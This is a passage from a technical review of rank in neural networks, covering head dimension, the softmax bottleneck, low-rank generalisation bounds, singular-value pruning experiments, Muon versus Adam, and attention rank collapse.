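Wider heads improved retrieval but made little difference to short tasks or pretraining loss. The larger models had only one run each, and the smaller models' scores, averaged over three runs, varied by 4 to 8 points between runs. The number of heads also changed with their width, so Tokui and colleagues trained small models with eight heads each, widening either the queries and keys or the values. These models scored 37.8 with wider queries and keys and 31.3 with wider values, which suggests that the rank of the query-key product is the more important limit.

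Part of the effect may come from how the models encode position. They use 64 dimensions of each query and key for this, whatever the head dimension d. That leaves 64 dimensions for comparing content alone when d = 128, and 448 when d = 512. Quadrupling d therefore gave each head seven times as many of these dimensions, and the gain might be smaller in a model that encodes position differently.

Other work seems to disagree about whether wider heads help. *Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* (2025) proves that increasing head dimension brings diminishing returns, particularly for long sequences. This is most plausible for heads that spread their attention over many tokens, because small errors in the scores then hardly change any one weight. A head that has to find one token among thousands is more sensitive to such errors. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports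 that fewer, larger heads improved the prediction of ordinary text, whereas Tokui and colleagues saw almost no change. However, the 2026 paper tested head dimensions from 8 to 128, and Tokui and colleagues tried none below 128, so most of the benefit for ordinary text may come below that size.

### The output layer's limit

The last layer of a language model multiplies an activation with D entries by a matrix with one row for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary. This gives V scores, which the softmax turns into probabilities for the next token. A table of the scores for every possible context, with one row per context, has rank at most D, which is usually much smaller than V. The log-probabilities are these scores minus one number per row, so their table has rank at most D + 1. If the table of true log-probabilities has a higher rank, the model can't match it exactly. Researchers call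 this limit the softmax bottleneck.

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that the limit is weaker than it seems. Even with D = 2, an output layer can give the most likely token in every context the right probability, to any desired accuracy. To see why, place the tokens' rows of the output matrix evenly around a circle. If h points towards one token, that token gets the highest score, and lengthening h from zero raises its probability from 1/V towards 1. (This is not a practical design. With about 50,000 tokens, neighbouring rows are so close together that near-certainty would require an h more than a billion times as long as a row.)

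The circle also shows that the rank of a table of probabilities can be misleading, because the bottleneck limits the rank of the scores, not of the probabilities. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) studied a table of probabilities for contexts of four tokens and found that the error of a low-rank approximation became negligible only after 10,000 to 15,000 dimensions. But if V contexts were each certain to be followed by a different token, the table would be the identity matrix, with rank V, and two dimensions would still be enough for the scores.

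Contexts with several likely next tokens need more dimensions. Suppose four tokens have their rows at the corners of a square. To make two of them equally likely and the others much less likely, h must give both the same high score. This works for adjacent corners but not for opposite ones: if two opposite corners have equal scores, the other two corners have the same average score, so at least one of them scores as high. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, prove that representing every possible choice of k equally likely tokens takes

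D ≥ 2k

when the vocabulary is large. With D = 4,096, k can be as high as 2,048, far more than the number of plausible next words in most contexts. This assumes that the rest of the network can supply an ideal h for each context. If h is only approximately right, the required dimension grows by a further factor of about log(V/k). Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, reach a similar conclusion for unequal probabilities: even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the most likely tokens.

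Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested whether real text exceeds the limit. For about 84,000 contexts from the training data of the Pythia models, Izzo counted how often each token came next, then fitted a table of scores to these distributions. The table had rank 2,560, the width of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. It matched the distributions much more closely than any Pythia model did, including the largest, which has 12 billion parameters. Something other than the rank of the output layer therefore caused most of the models' errors on these contexts. The fit was an easier task than language modeling, because it could use a separate h for each context and covered only about 84,000 contexts, while the models made about 300 billion predictions in training. Izzo leaves open whether the low-rank fit would stay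 as good with many more contexts.

Godey and Artzi argue that the output layer does more harm by impeding training. The error signal has one entry for each of the V tokens, but the earlier layers receive only the D numbers produced by multiplying it by the transposed output matrix. In several families of language models, this step removed 95 to 99 per cent of the signal's length. That figure overstates the damage, because the removed part consists of score changes that no change in h could produce with the current output matrix.

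Their training experiment is more informative. They trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters each and the same 4,096-wide transformer, varying the maximum rank of the output layer from 32 to 4,096. The loss fell with every increase in rank. The rank-4,096 model needed only 700 million tokens to match the final loss of the rank-32 model, which had trained on about 11 billion. Doubling the rank from 2,048 to 4,096 still raised the average score on other tasks by 0.55 points. The output layer's rank matters in practice, but this experiment can't show whether the cause is slower training or a smaller set of possible distributions.

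To separate these causes, Godey and Artzi used an artificial language in which each sequence repeats a single token. An output layer of rank 2 can represent this language, but a transformer with D = 576 failed to learn it properly when the vocabulary was large. This result supports their explanation. However, the total amount of training text stayed the same, so each token appeared about 40,000 times with the smallest vocabulary and about 300 times with the largest. Having fewer examples of each token would also make learning harder.

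The limit probably affects small models most. *Why do small language models underperform?* found signs that the output layer's rank could hurt narrow models but was not a major problem for wider ones. In small transformers trained on three-word patterns from children's stories, Zucchet and colleagues found that a larger D helped substantially when many next words were possible and hardly at all when the next word was certain.

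### Low rank and generalisation

Losing capacity can also be an advantage. In statistical learning theory, capacity means how well a family of functions can fit random noise. A network from a family with little capacity can't fit noise well, so its error on the training data is a better guide to its error on new data. The difference between these two errors is the generalisation gap.

Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio (2024), in *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers*, prove an upper bound on this gap that grows like

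L r √(h/n)

where L is the number of layers, r the maximum rank of a layer, h the maximum width and n the number of training examples. The full bound also contains the product of the layers' largest singular values and a constant raised to the power L. Halving the rank of every layer halves the bound if the other factors stay the same. An older bound based on the sum of squared weights grows like r^(L/2) for the same networks, because the ranks of the layers multiply.

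Two other earlier bounds grow like √(L³rh/n). Even ignoring its exponential constant, the new bound improves on them only if r is smaller than L, and few networks have a rank below their number of layers in every layer. The new bound is also too large to be a useful guarantee. With eight layers of rank 10 and width 512 and 50,000 examples, L r √(h/n) is about 8, but the gap can't exceed 1 for a loss between 0 and 1. Pinto and colleagues believe that the exponential constant comes from their method of proof and might be removed.

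A layer of rank 1 simplifies the network further, because everything after it is a function of one number. The later layers therefore barely affect the bound. Pinto and colleagues extend this idea to neural collapse in general, but the theorem they cite covers only functions of one number. With ten classes, the collapsed layers can have rank 9, so the theorem doesn't apply directly.

*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) gives a result closer to the parameter count. For exactly low-rank layers, the number of examples needed grows with the sum over layers of

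rank × (input width + output width)

multiplied by the number of layers, plus a term that depends only on depth. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, reducing the rank to 256 makes its contribution 16 times smaller. Other versions of the bound allow small singular values that are not exactly zero, which is more realistic for trained layers. All of them require low rank in the weight matrices, so low-rank activations alone are not enough, and the paper notes that smaller networks and layers don't always meet this condition.

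A network can have a small generalisation gap and still have a large error. If a layer without a residual connection had rank zero, the network would give the same answer to every input and do about equally badly on training and test data. Rangamani and Unal saw a milder version of this with excessive weight decay, where the layers collapsed but training and test error both rose.

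## What happens when part of a layer's spectrum is removed?

To find out which directions in a weight matrix a trained network uses, researchers remove some of them and measure how much worse the network performs. They compute the matrix's singular value decomposition, set chosen singular values to zero, rebuild the matrix and run the network again.

Setting ν_r to zero removes one term of the decomposition, which changes the layer's output for an input x by ν_r(v_r·x)u_r. The average squared length of this change is

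ν_r² × (the mean of (v_r·x)² over the inputs)

A direction with a small singular value can still contribute substantially to a layer's output if the inputs along it are large. For example, a direction with singular value 0.2 and inputs of typical size 20 contributes outputs of size 4, while one with singular value 2 and inputs of typical size 1 contributes outputs of size 2.

### Removing a tenth at a time

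In *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization*, Hsu, Hua and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned, or further trained, a 12-layer BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. They then sorted each layer's singular values into ten equal groups and removed the same group from every layer at once.

| Tenth removed | Average singular value | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (largest) | 2.67 | 25.4% |
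| 2 | 1.93 | 6.7% |
| 3 | 1.62 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 1.38 | 2.2% |
| 5 | 1.18 | 1.1% |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.9% |
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.7% |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.4% |
| 9 | 0.52 | 0.1% |
| 10 (smallest) | 0.35 | 4.9% |

The drop in performance shrank steadily from the first group, which held the largest singular values, to the ninth, then rose sharply for the tenth. Removing this last group did more harm than removing the third, whose singular values were over four times as large. Hsu and colleagues saw a marked drop from removing the smallest tenth in most of the eight language tasks they tried.

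Staats and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that had no fine-tuning. They removed a tenth of the singular values from all matrices of one type at a time, such as the query matrices, and measured the rise in perplexity on text from books. (Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better.) In every type of matrix, removing the largest tenth did the most harm. In the query, key and value matrices, the harm declined further down the spectrum. The attention-output matrices, whose spectra look nearly random, were less sensitive overall.

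In the up- and down-projections, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values raised perplexity more than removing a tenth from the middle. These are the matrices in which Staats and colleagues had found singular values below the lower Marchenko-Pastur edge, with singular vectors that overlapped the activation eigenvectors. The removal experiment shows that the model uses these small singular values.

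The shape of the matrices explains part of the result. In a random square matrix, the smallest tenth of the singular values accounts for only 0.08 per cent of the sum of squares, so removing it barely changes the matrix. In a random matrix with four times as many rows as columns, like a transposed down-projection, the smallest tenth accounts for about 3.3 per cent. But a middle tenth of the same rectangular matrix accounts for about 9 per cent, so if shape were the only factor, removing the middle tenth would have a larger effect. The directions with the smallest singular values must also receive larger inputs or have more influence on later layers.

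### Cuts that improve the answers

Sharma, Ash and Misra found in *The Truth is in There* (2023) that removing small singular values can improve a language model. They replaced a single weight matrix with a low-rank approximation, without further training. For each task, they searched over feedforward matrices, layers and ranks, chose the combination that worked best on a fifth of the examples, and measured accuracy on the rest.

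| Task | GPT-J, before and after | Llama 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about people and places (CounterFact) | 13.1% → 24.0% | 35.6% → 37.6% |
| Questions needing several facts (HotPotQA) | 19.6% → 19.5% | 16.5% → 17.2% |
| Gender of the subject of a biography | 70.9% → 97.5% | 75.5% → 88.4% |
| Inferences about what people know | 37.1% → 38.3% | 44.8% → 63.4% |

The cuts were often extreme. On CounterFact, the best cut kept 1 per cent of the directions in the up-projection of GPT-J's last block. Most of the gains came from cuts in later blocks, and similar cuts in early blocks made the answers worse. The attention matrices could also lose much of their rank, but this improved the answers little.

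The corrected answers tended to be facts that were rare in GPT-J's training data. Before the cut, the model often answered these questions with a common word such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the small singular values, the model gave either common words or wrong answers of the right type. They suggest that the two parts of the matrix push the output toward different answers, and that the model produces a common word when they conflict.

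*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) also finds that the full model often predicts generic words where the truncated model gives the right answer. It attributes the change to a shift from word associations in the feedforward layers to answers inferred from the context. That explanation fits reasoning tasks better than CounterFact, where the prompt doesn't contain the answer.

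Two other results make it doubtful that the small singular values were the problem. Sharma and colleagues got a similar improvement on CounterFact by zeroing the smallest individual weights, which weakens the same matrix in a different way. Removing a layer's matrix completely could also beat leaving it intact, although the low-rank version did better. Weakening the matrix may therefore account for much of the gain.

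Some gains may also reflect a changed preference between two possible answers. On the task about what people know, GPT-J and a smaller model, RoBERTa, both scored 37.1 per cent before the cut. A model that always gave the rarer answer could get that score, and in that case always giving the more common answer would score 62.9 per cent. Llama 2's improved score of 63.4 per cent is only slightly higher. A changed preference can't explain the gains on CounterFact, where the model has to produce the answer rather than choose between two.

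### Does the order of fine-tuning explain the disagreement?

Staats and colleagues propose that small singular values matter mainly after fine-tuning. Hsu and colleagues removed them from fine-tuned models, while Sharma and colleagues did no fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues tested this idea with BERT and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. They removed one tenth of the singular values from every matrix except the embeddings, either before or after fine-tuning.

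Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning left the final accuracy within the variation between five training runs, but removing them afterwards reduced accuracy sharply. The largest tenth mattered in both cases. Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning relies on the small singular values and their vectors.

But when the removal came first, fine-tuning could also repair much of the damage, as Hsu and colleagues' compression results suggest. They fine-tuned BERT, kept only the largest 33 per cent of the singular values in each layer, and found that the average score on seven language tasks fell from 84.1 to 42.9. A second round of fine-tuning raised it to 80.1, although the compressed layers could not regain their lost rank. The model therefore regained most of its lost performance without the removed directions. A fairer comparison would retrain BERT after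 both removals, or after neither.

Pythia is also hard to reconcile with a strict version of the explanation, because its smallest singular values already mattered without fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues found that the corresponding directions align with the activations late in pretraining, so fine-tuning may strengthen a role they already have.

The original studies also measured different things. Hsu and colleagues cut every layer at once, whereas Sharma and colleagues searched for a single matrix to cut and kept the cut that gave the most correct answers. When Sharma and colleagues cut an up-projection in GPT-J, the model got slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, and its perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.0. The Pythia result went in the same direction. A cut can therefore improve answers to one kind of question while harming general prediction, whether it comes before or after fine-tuning.

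The order of fine-tuning is a plausible part of the explanation for small models, but it hasn't been tested on larger ones, including those with the largest gains. The before-and-after test used one task and a BERT with about 110 million parameters, while GPT-J has 6 billion and Llama 2 has 7 billion. Fine-tuning GPT-J on factual questions and then repeating Sharma and colleagues' cuts would test the explanation directly.

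Staats and colleagues also warn that pruning an aligned model, one trained to behave as its developers intend, could remove the alignment. They infer this from the fine-tuning result and did not test an aligned model.

### Approximating outputs instead of weights

Plain truncation gives the best low-rank approximation of a matrix when all input directions count equally, but in a trained network they don't. *Compressing Transformers* (Yu and Wu, 2023) reports that transformer features are close to low rank although the weights are not, so a layer can need far fewer directions to reproduce its outputs than to reproduce its weights.

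For inputs with mean zero and covariance C, the mean squared error from replacing W with W′ is the sum of the squared entries of

(W − W′)C^(1/2)

The best replacement of rank k comes from the k leading eigenvectors of the output covariance WCWᵀ. If the columns of U_k are these eigenvectors, it is

W′ = U_kU_kᵀW

This method computes the layer's original output and keeps only the k directions in which it varies most. The error is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues, so it is small whenever the outputs are close to low rank, even if W is not.

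Suppose W scales two perpendicular input directions by 1 and 2 and sends them to perpendicular outputs. If the inputs have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1 along those directions, the output variances are 100 and 0.04. Plain truncation to rank 1 keeps the direction with singular value 2 and loses 99.96 per cent of the output variance. Data-aware truncation keeps the direction with singular value 1 and loses 0.04 per cent. Guth and colleagues' projections of weights onto the activations' main directions worked for much the same reason.

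Yu and Wu removed 33 per cent of the parameters of the vision transformer DeiT-B and lost 0.23 per cent in accuracy on ImageNet, using only 2,000 unlabelled images. After truncation, they tuned the whole compressed network to reproduce the original's features, so truncation alone does not account for the result.

Hsu and colleagues weight each input by its estimated effect on the loss before truncating the matrix. The gradient for the weight from input j to neuron i is δᵢxⱼ. They average its square over the training data, then sum over the neurons to get one importance score per input. They multiply the weights on each input by the square root of its score, truncate the matrix, and divide by the same factor. Inputs with large values tend to get high scores, so the method partly accounts for the activations as well as the task.

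With this weighting, removing the smallest tenth reduced performance by 0.2 per cent instead of 4.9, though the two tenths contain different directions because the weighting changes the singular vectors. When a third of the directions were kept, the weighted method's average score before further fine-tuning was 59.4, compared with 42.9 for plain truncation. It scored higher even though it often reproduced the weights less accurately, which is good evidence that closeness to the original matrix is the wrong goal for compression.

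Later methods build on both ideas. *LoRAP* (2024) lists approaches based on activations and on loss weighting as successors to plain truncation. Earlier researchers had compensated for the damage from truncation by training the compressed model to imitate the original. *Memory-Efficient Vision Transformers* (2024) uses the statistics of each layer's inputs and chooses different ranks for different layers, because some tolerate much less reduction than others. For language models, *Compressing What Matters* (2026) combines data-aware approximation with the importance of individual neurons.

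All of these methods have to remove many directions to save space. A square matrix stored as two factors takes less room than the original only if it keeps fewer than half of its directions.

### The Marchenko-Pastur edge as a cut-off

Random-matrix theory provides a cut-off that needs no data, the upper Marchenko-Pastur edge. Singular values above the edge are kept, and the bulk is treated as noise. Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, tested this cut-off on small image classifiers. Applying it to every layer of a modified LeNet trained on CIFAR-10 gave 76.3 per cent accuracy with either of two estimates of the edge. Choosing between the estimates layer by layer gave 76.4 per cent accuracy with 69.2 per cent compression. An existing method that learns the rank of each layer reached 72.6 per cent accuracy with 32.0 per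 cent compression.

The paper gives no accuracy for the uncompressed LeNet, so we can't tell how much accuracy was lost through compression. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, removing the singular values in the bulk reduced accuracy from 98.3 to 94.2 per cent. This more than tripled the error rate, so even in a network this small the bulk contained something useful.

A strict cut is even less practical where the random law fits best. Berlyand and colleagues show a layer of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 with 99.73 per cent of its spectrum in the fitted bulk. The model has a width of 768, and removing the bulk from a matrix with 768 singular values would leave only about two. Berlyand and colleagues call such a cut too coarse.

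They compared three ways of setting individual weights to zero in this model, each followed by brief fine-tuning. The first removes the smallest weights. The second uses the Marchenko-Pastur edge directly to decide which part of each matrix to remove or thin out. The third, their own method, removes the smallest weights when the pruning target is low. For higher targets, it removes more weights than the target requires and then restores the most useful ones, and the Marchenko-Pastur fit helps set how much each layer may lose. The unpruned model scored 85.11 per cent on ImageNet.

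| Share of weights removed | Smallest weights | Edge used directly | Removal and restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 84.46% | 84.55% | 84.64% |
| 50% | 81.67% | 82.57% | 83.37% |
| 70% | 67.44% | 71.53% | 78.01% |

Using the edge directly helped when many weights had to be removed, so the fit contains information about what can be removed from a layer. Restoring useful weights helped more, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the fit from the effect of restoring weights. Testing restoration without the fit would show how much the random law adds.

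### Outliers and bulk in attention

In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) removed singular values either above or below an estimated edge in the spectra of large language models' attention matrices. Below the edge, they removed a random selection, equal in number to those above it. They tested the models on everyday situations (HellaSwag), exam questions (MMLU) and physical common sense (PIQA), where guessing would score about 25, 25 and 50 per cent respectively.

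| Model and matrices | Removed | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, all attention | All above the edge | 81.4 → 25.6 | 62.7 → 26.9 | 82.3 → 50.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, all attention | Same number as above, from below | 76.0 → 71.0 | 45.8 → 32.9 | 79.0 → 75.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, attention-output | Same number as above, from below | 82.1 → 78.9 | 66.0 → 60.6 | 81.2 → 79.7 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, value | Same number as above, from below | 82.1 → 64.9 | 66.0 → 25.4 | 81.2 → 77.9 |

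Removing the outliers reduced Mistral's performance to chance. Removing bulk values from LLaMA-2 did less damage, but the margin by which it beat chance on exam questions still fell by about 60 per cent. Dewage and colleagues report outlier removal only for Mistral and bulk removal only for the LLaMA models, so the main comparison is also between different models.

Dewage and colleagues probably also set their edge too low. They estimate the variance of the random part by dividing the median squared singular value by one plus the ratio of the matrix's longer side to its shorter side. For a random square matrix, this gives only about a third of the true variance. The usual formula would then put the upper edge of the squared singular values at about a third of its correct value, and about 31 per cent of the singular values in a purely random matrix would count as outliers. Dewage and colleagues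 report 37 per cent for LLaMA-2's query matrices and 34 per cent for its attention-output matrices, so most of these outliers may belong to the bulk. This would also explain why they find so many in attention-output matrices, which Staats and colleagues found to be nearly random in other models.

Removing the same number of singular values also doesn't control for their size. In a random square matrix, the top 31 per cent of singular values account for about 72 per cent of the sum of squares. Deleting them would be destructive whether or not training had shaped them, so Mistral's collapse is weak evidence of where its learned structure lies. The bulk-removal results are less affected, because even if the edge is set too low, the values below it are still in the lower part of the spectrum.

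The value matrices of LLaMA-3 provide the clearest evidence that removing bulk singular values can do serious harm. Removing 7,013 of them, about a fifth of the matrices' singular values, reduced exam performance to the level of guessing. These matrices are four times as wide as they are tall, so even their small singular values are well above zero. The cut removed about 15 per cent of their squared strength, compared with about 8 per cent for the attention-output matrices. That difference explains some of the extra damage but probably not all of it, because exam scores fell by 41 points for the value matrices and 5 for the attention-output matrices. Dewage and colleagues suggest that what the value matrices learned is spread over many singular values. They used one random selection of values per test and recommend repeating the removals with other selections.

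### Random directions can still be needed

Removing the bulk can damage a network even when the bulk contains nothing learned. Staats and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with its first two layers frozen at their random starting weights. The normal network reached 53.5 per cent accuracy and the frozen one 46 per cent. They then removed singular values from the first two layers of each network until the sum of the singular values had fallen by 80 per cent. The normal network still scored about 50 per cent, while the frozen one dropped to chance level.

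The later layers had learned to use the frozen layers' random outputs, so a bulk direction can be random in origin and still be necessary. The same researchers found that a network trained in the lazy regime lost much of its accuracy when they removed the smallest 20 per cent of its singular values, whereas a normally trained network hardly changed. Pruning by the Marchenko-Pastur edge is therefore riskiest in networks whose weights have moved least from their random start, which are also the networks whose spectra best fit the Marchenko-Pastur law.

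## Is falling rank a sign of damage or of learning?

Removing directions from a trained network shows which ones it uses, but not whether a fall in rank during training did any harm. Weight decay and neural collapse can both lower a layer's rank in a network that performs well. To judge whether a fall in rank is harmful, we need to measure both rank and performance in comparable networks.

Many such measurements come from comparing two optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. Language models trained with the Muon optimiser keep a higher rank than the same models trained with Adam, and often reach a lower loss.

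### How Muon equalises an update

Muon adds up recent gradients into a momentum matrix, with older gradients counting for less. Suppose the singular value decomposition of this matrix is

m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Muon then changes the weights by a multiple of

u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

It keeps the directions and discards their strengths, so every direction gets a step of the same size. Computing a full decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates the result by applying a polynomial to the matrix several times. Goyal and Ramkumar (2026), in *Spectrally Targeted Muon*, give the example

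p(x) = 3x − 3.2x³ + 1.2x⁵

which acts on each singular value separately. Four rounds take a singular value of 0.1 through 0.30, 0.81 and 1.15 to 1.00.

Adam rescales each entry of the gradient instead of each direction. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why this difference matters when some facts are rare in the training data. The paper treats a weight matrix as a memory that stores each fact as an outer product osᵀ. The key s might stand for "the United Nations headquarters is located in" and the answer o for "New York City".

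Suppose there are two facts, one making up 90 per cent of the data and the other 10 per cent, with perpendicular keys and perpendicular answers. With a squared-error loss and weights that start at zero, the first step of gradient descent is proportional to

0.9 o₁s₁ᵀ + 0.1 o₂s₂ᵀ

Gradient descent therefore learns the common fact nine times as fast. Muon replaces both coefficients with 1 and learns the two facts equally fast.

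Adam's result depends on how the vectors lie. Without its running averages, Adam replaces each entry of the gradient with its sign. If the keys and answers lie along the coordinate axes, the two facts again get equal steps. But if s₁ and o₁ are both (1, 1)/√2, and s₂ and o₂ are both (1, −1)/√2, the matrix is

(0.5 0.4; 0.4 0.5)

All four entries are positive, so Adam's update is a matrix of ones. That matrix equals 2o₁s₁ᵀ, which has rank one and no component for the rare fact.

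Wang and colleagues prove a general version for a one-layer memory with many facts, perpendicular vectors and no momentum. By the time the best-learned fact has a probability close to 1, Muon has learned the worst-learned fact almost as well. With gradient descent, the probability of the worst-learned fact at that point goes to zero as the number of facts grows. Adam can behave either way, depending on the vectors.

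### Rank and loss under the two optimisers

In language models with 160 million parameters, Wang and colleagues found that Muon gave a higher effective rank than Adam throughout training, across ten random starts. After 10,000 steps on web text, the validation loss was 3.57 with Muon and 3.92 with Adam. They also trained models on synthetic biographies of more than 200,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Models trained with either optimiser learned the people who appeared often almost perfectly, but those trained with Muon did much better on the rare ones.

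Higher rank helped more in some matrices than in others. Muon also flattened the spectra of the query and key matrices, yet using it for those matrices alone lowered the loss only from 3.92 to 3.89. Using it for the value, attention-output and feedforward matrices lowered the loss to 3.59, which is 94 per cent of the full improvement. Wang and colleagues think these matrices benefit because they store the model's facts.

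*The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026) also reports higher rank and lower loss with Muon in small language models. The paper defines effective rank as the square of the sum of the singular values, divided by the sum of their squares. In one attention matrix of a 124-million-parameter model, the effective rank was 58.0 with Muon and 22.2 with AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay. A random matrix of this width would score at least 550, so even the matrix trained with Muon had most of its strength in relatively few directions. These figures come from one run per optimiser at the same learning rate, which may not suit both equally well.

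The result reversed in a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, with the same architecture and training budget for both optimisers. AdamW performed better there, and it didn't lose rank as it had on text. Beneventano and colleagues suggest that Muon's equal steps help when a task needs many directions, and can be unnecessary or harmful when it needs few. They call the evidence directional. (An AI system wrote all but one section of their paper, with the researchers reviewing its drafts.)

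A later benchmark, *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), casts doubt on whether the reversal is typical of vision. It compares the optimisers on two language models and two vision transformers, one of them trained on a version of the CIFAR-100 image dataset in which some classes are 100 times rarer than others. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons with equal data. Muon was also more sensitive to its settings. A randomly chosen configuration lowered its validation performance by 13.7 per cent on average, compared with 7.5 per cent for AdamW. The earlier reversal might therefore reflect a poor choice of settings for Muon.

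Networks with different ranks can also perform equally well. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, trained two language models with 561 million parameters and tuned them to reach similar benchmark scores. The stable rank of the query, key and value matrices was still notably higher in the model trained with Muon.

### Does the higher rank cause the lower loss?

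These comparisons change the whole optimiser, including the size and direction of every step, so they can't isolate the effect of rank. Goyal and Ramkumar came closer by training a 12-layer language model with versions of Muon that equalised only the strongest or only the weakest directions of the momentum matrix and left the others at their original size. Equalising a direction always amplified it, because all the original singular values were far below 1.

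| Directions that the optimiser equalised | Final validation loss | Effective rank of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| All (ordinary Muon) | 3.280 | High |
| All but the few strongest | 3.309 | High |
| The weaker ones, with a lower cut-off | 3.409 | High |
| Roughly the strongest 28% | 3.425 | Very low |
| Roughly the strongest 1% | 3.875 | Very low |
| None (AdamW with a gradual start) | 3.396 | Low |

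Equalising the weak directions, which amplifies them, gave nearly all of Muon's benefit, even though they made up only about 13 per cent of the squared size of the momentum matrix. Higher rank was not enough to produce a low loss. The model trained with AdamW lost much of its rank and still did slightly better than the high-rank model in the third row. Similarly, in an image classifier, equalising only the strongest directions gave much flatter weight spectra than plain gradient descent with momentum, but accuracy moved towards that of plain gradient descent as fewer directions were equalised.

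Muon's advantage may come from the size of its steps along different directions. In *Spectral Allocation*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the best step size along each singular direction of the momentum matrix, using text that had not been used to compute the gradient. The best step along the strongest direction was small, about the size Muon already takes. For most of the others, it was several times larger. A modified Muon that took larger steps along those directions reached the same loss with 13 to 24 per cent less training text. If so, Muon lowers the loss by distributing its steps better, and the higher rank of the weights could be a by-product.

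### Low rank as a preference for simple functions

A tendency towards low rank can also improve predictions on new data. In 2021, Huh and colleagues called this tendency the low-rank simplicity bias of deep networks. The idea is that a network that favours few directions will learn the main pattern in its data without fitting much of the noise.

Lower rank can help when most directions carry no signal. Suppose a layer has to estimate strengths along 100 known directions, and limited data gives each estimate an error with standard deviation 0.5. If ten directions have a true strength of 2 and the rest have zero, using all 100 estimates gives a total expected squared error of 100 × 0.25 = 25. Using only the estimates for the ten nonzero directions and setting the rest to zero reduces it to 10 × 0.25 = 2.5.

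Spreading the same total squared strength evenly gives each direction a strength of about 0.63. Using all the estimates still gives an error of 25, but keeping only ten gives 38.5, because the layer loses 90 real directions. A preference for low rank therefore helps only if the task needs few directions. Rangamani and Unal's networks had such a task, since their targets depended on only two directions of the input. Remembering thousands of unrelated facts is closer to the evenly spread case.

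Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026), in *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, cite Huh and colleagues' work among several studies that link low-dimensional features to better generalisation. But they argue that such features arose in their own networks instead because training explored too few directions to learn the task. Low-dimensional features can thus occur in both good and bad networks, and a correlation between rank and accuracy in one kind of network may not hold in another.

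### When attention makes all tokens alike

The clearest case of damage is a form of output rank collapse in transformers. Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of the vectors it attends to, which makes the vectors more alike. Suppose two tokens have vectors c + d and c − d, where c is what they share and d is how they differ. If each token puts a weight of 0.8 on itself and 0.2 on the other, attention turns the vectors into c + 0.6d and c − 0.6d.

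If a residual connection, also called a skip connection, adds back α times the original vector, each layer changes the ratio of the difference to the shared part by a factor of

(α + 0.6)/(α + 1)

With α = 1, about 7 per cent of the relative difference survives 12 layers. With α = 0.02, only about 0.25 per cent does. (Real layers also contain value matrices and feedforward parts, which can make the tokens more different again.)

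Once the tokens are alike, training has trouble separating them. Attention weights sum to 1, so if every token carries the same vector, the weighted average is that vector whatever the weights are. Changing the query and key matrices then has no effect on the output, so they receive no gradient.

### An attempt to repair the collapse

Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, deliberately produced this collapse in small language models with 12 and 24 layers. They trained each model normally for 1,500 steps, then lowered α from 1 to 0.02 over the next 1,500. To measure the collapse, they subtracted the average token vector from the last block's outputs and computed the stable rank of the result. They counted a model as collapsed when the stable rank fell below 1.5.

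The collapse was harmful and persistent. The collapsed models had losses between 7.55 and 7.63, barely better than the 7.64 of a model that predicts tokens only from their overall frequency. Healthy models had a loss almost 2 lower. Attention in the collapsed models had become nearly uniform, and another 4,000 steps of training did not restore the rank at either depth.

Hofmann and Mäder then added loss terms that penalised low rank or similarity between tokens. One, a hinge, was designed to keep pushing the rank up however low it fell. Its gradient was about 9 per cent as large as the main task's gradient, and about 30 per cent in a stronger version. None of the terms restored the rank, even at up to ten times the strength.

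In 17 of 18 collapsed models, the task gradient on the query and key matrices was below 0.000001 in every block, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy models. The hinge's gradient did not reach the right weights, because it was strong near the input and very weak near the output. By the end of those runs, the stable rank was 8 or 9 in the first block but only 1.6 to 2.7 by the middle of the network.

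Raising α back to 1 restored the rank in all 18 models. This comparison favours the skip connection, because the added terms were tested with α still at 0.02, which kept causing the collapse. The experiment doesn't show whether an added term would help once that cause was removed.

But removing the cause did not always restore a collapsed model. Every model was still healthy when α fell past 0.1, yet when the researchers set α straight back to 0.1 in collapsed models, only 7 of 18 recovered. Setting it to 0.6 restored all eight models they tested. The collapsed weights therefore needed a stronger skip connection to recover than healthy weights needed to stay healthy.

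### Missing modes in generative models

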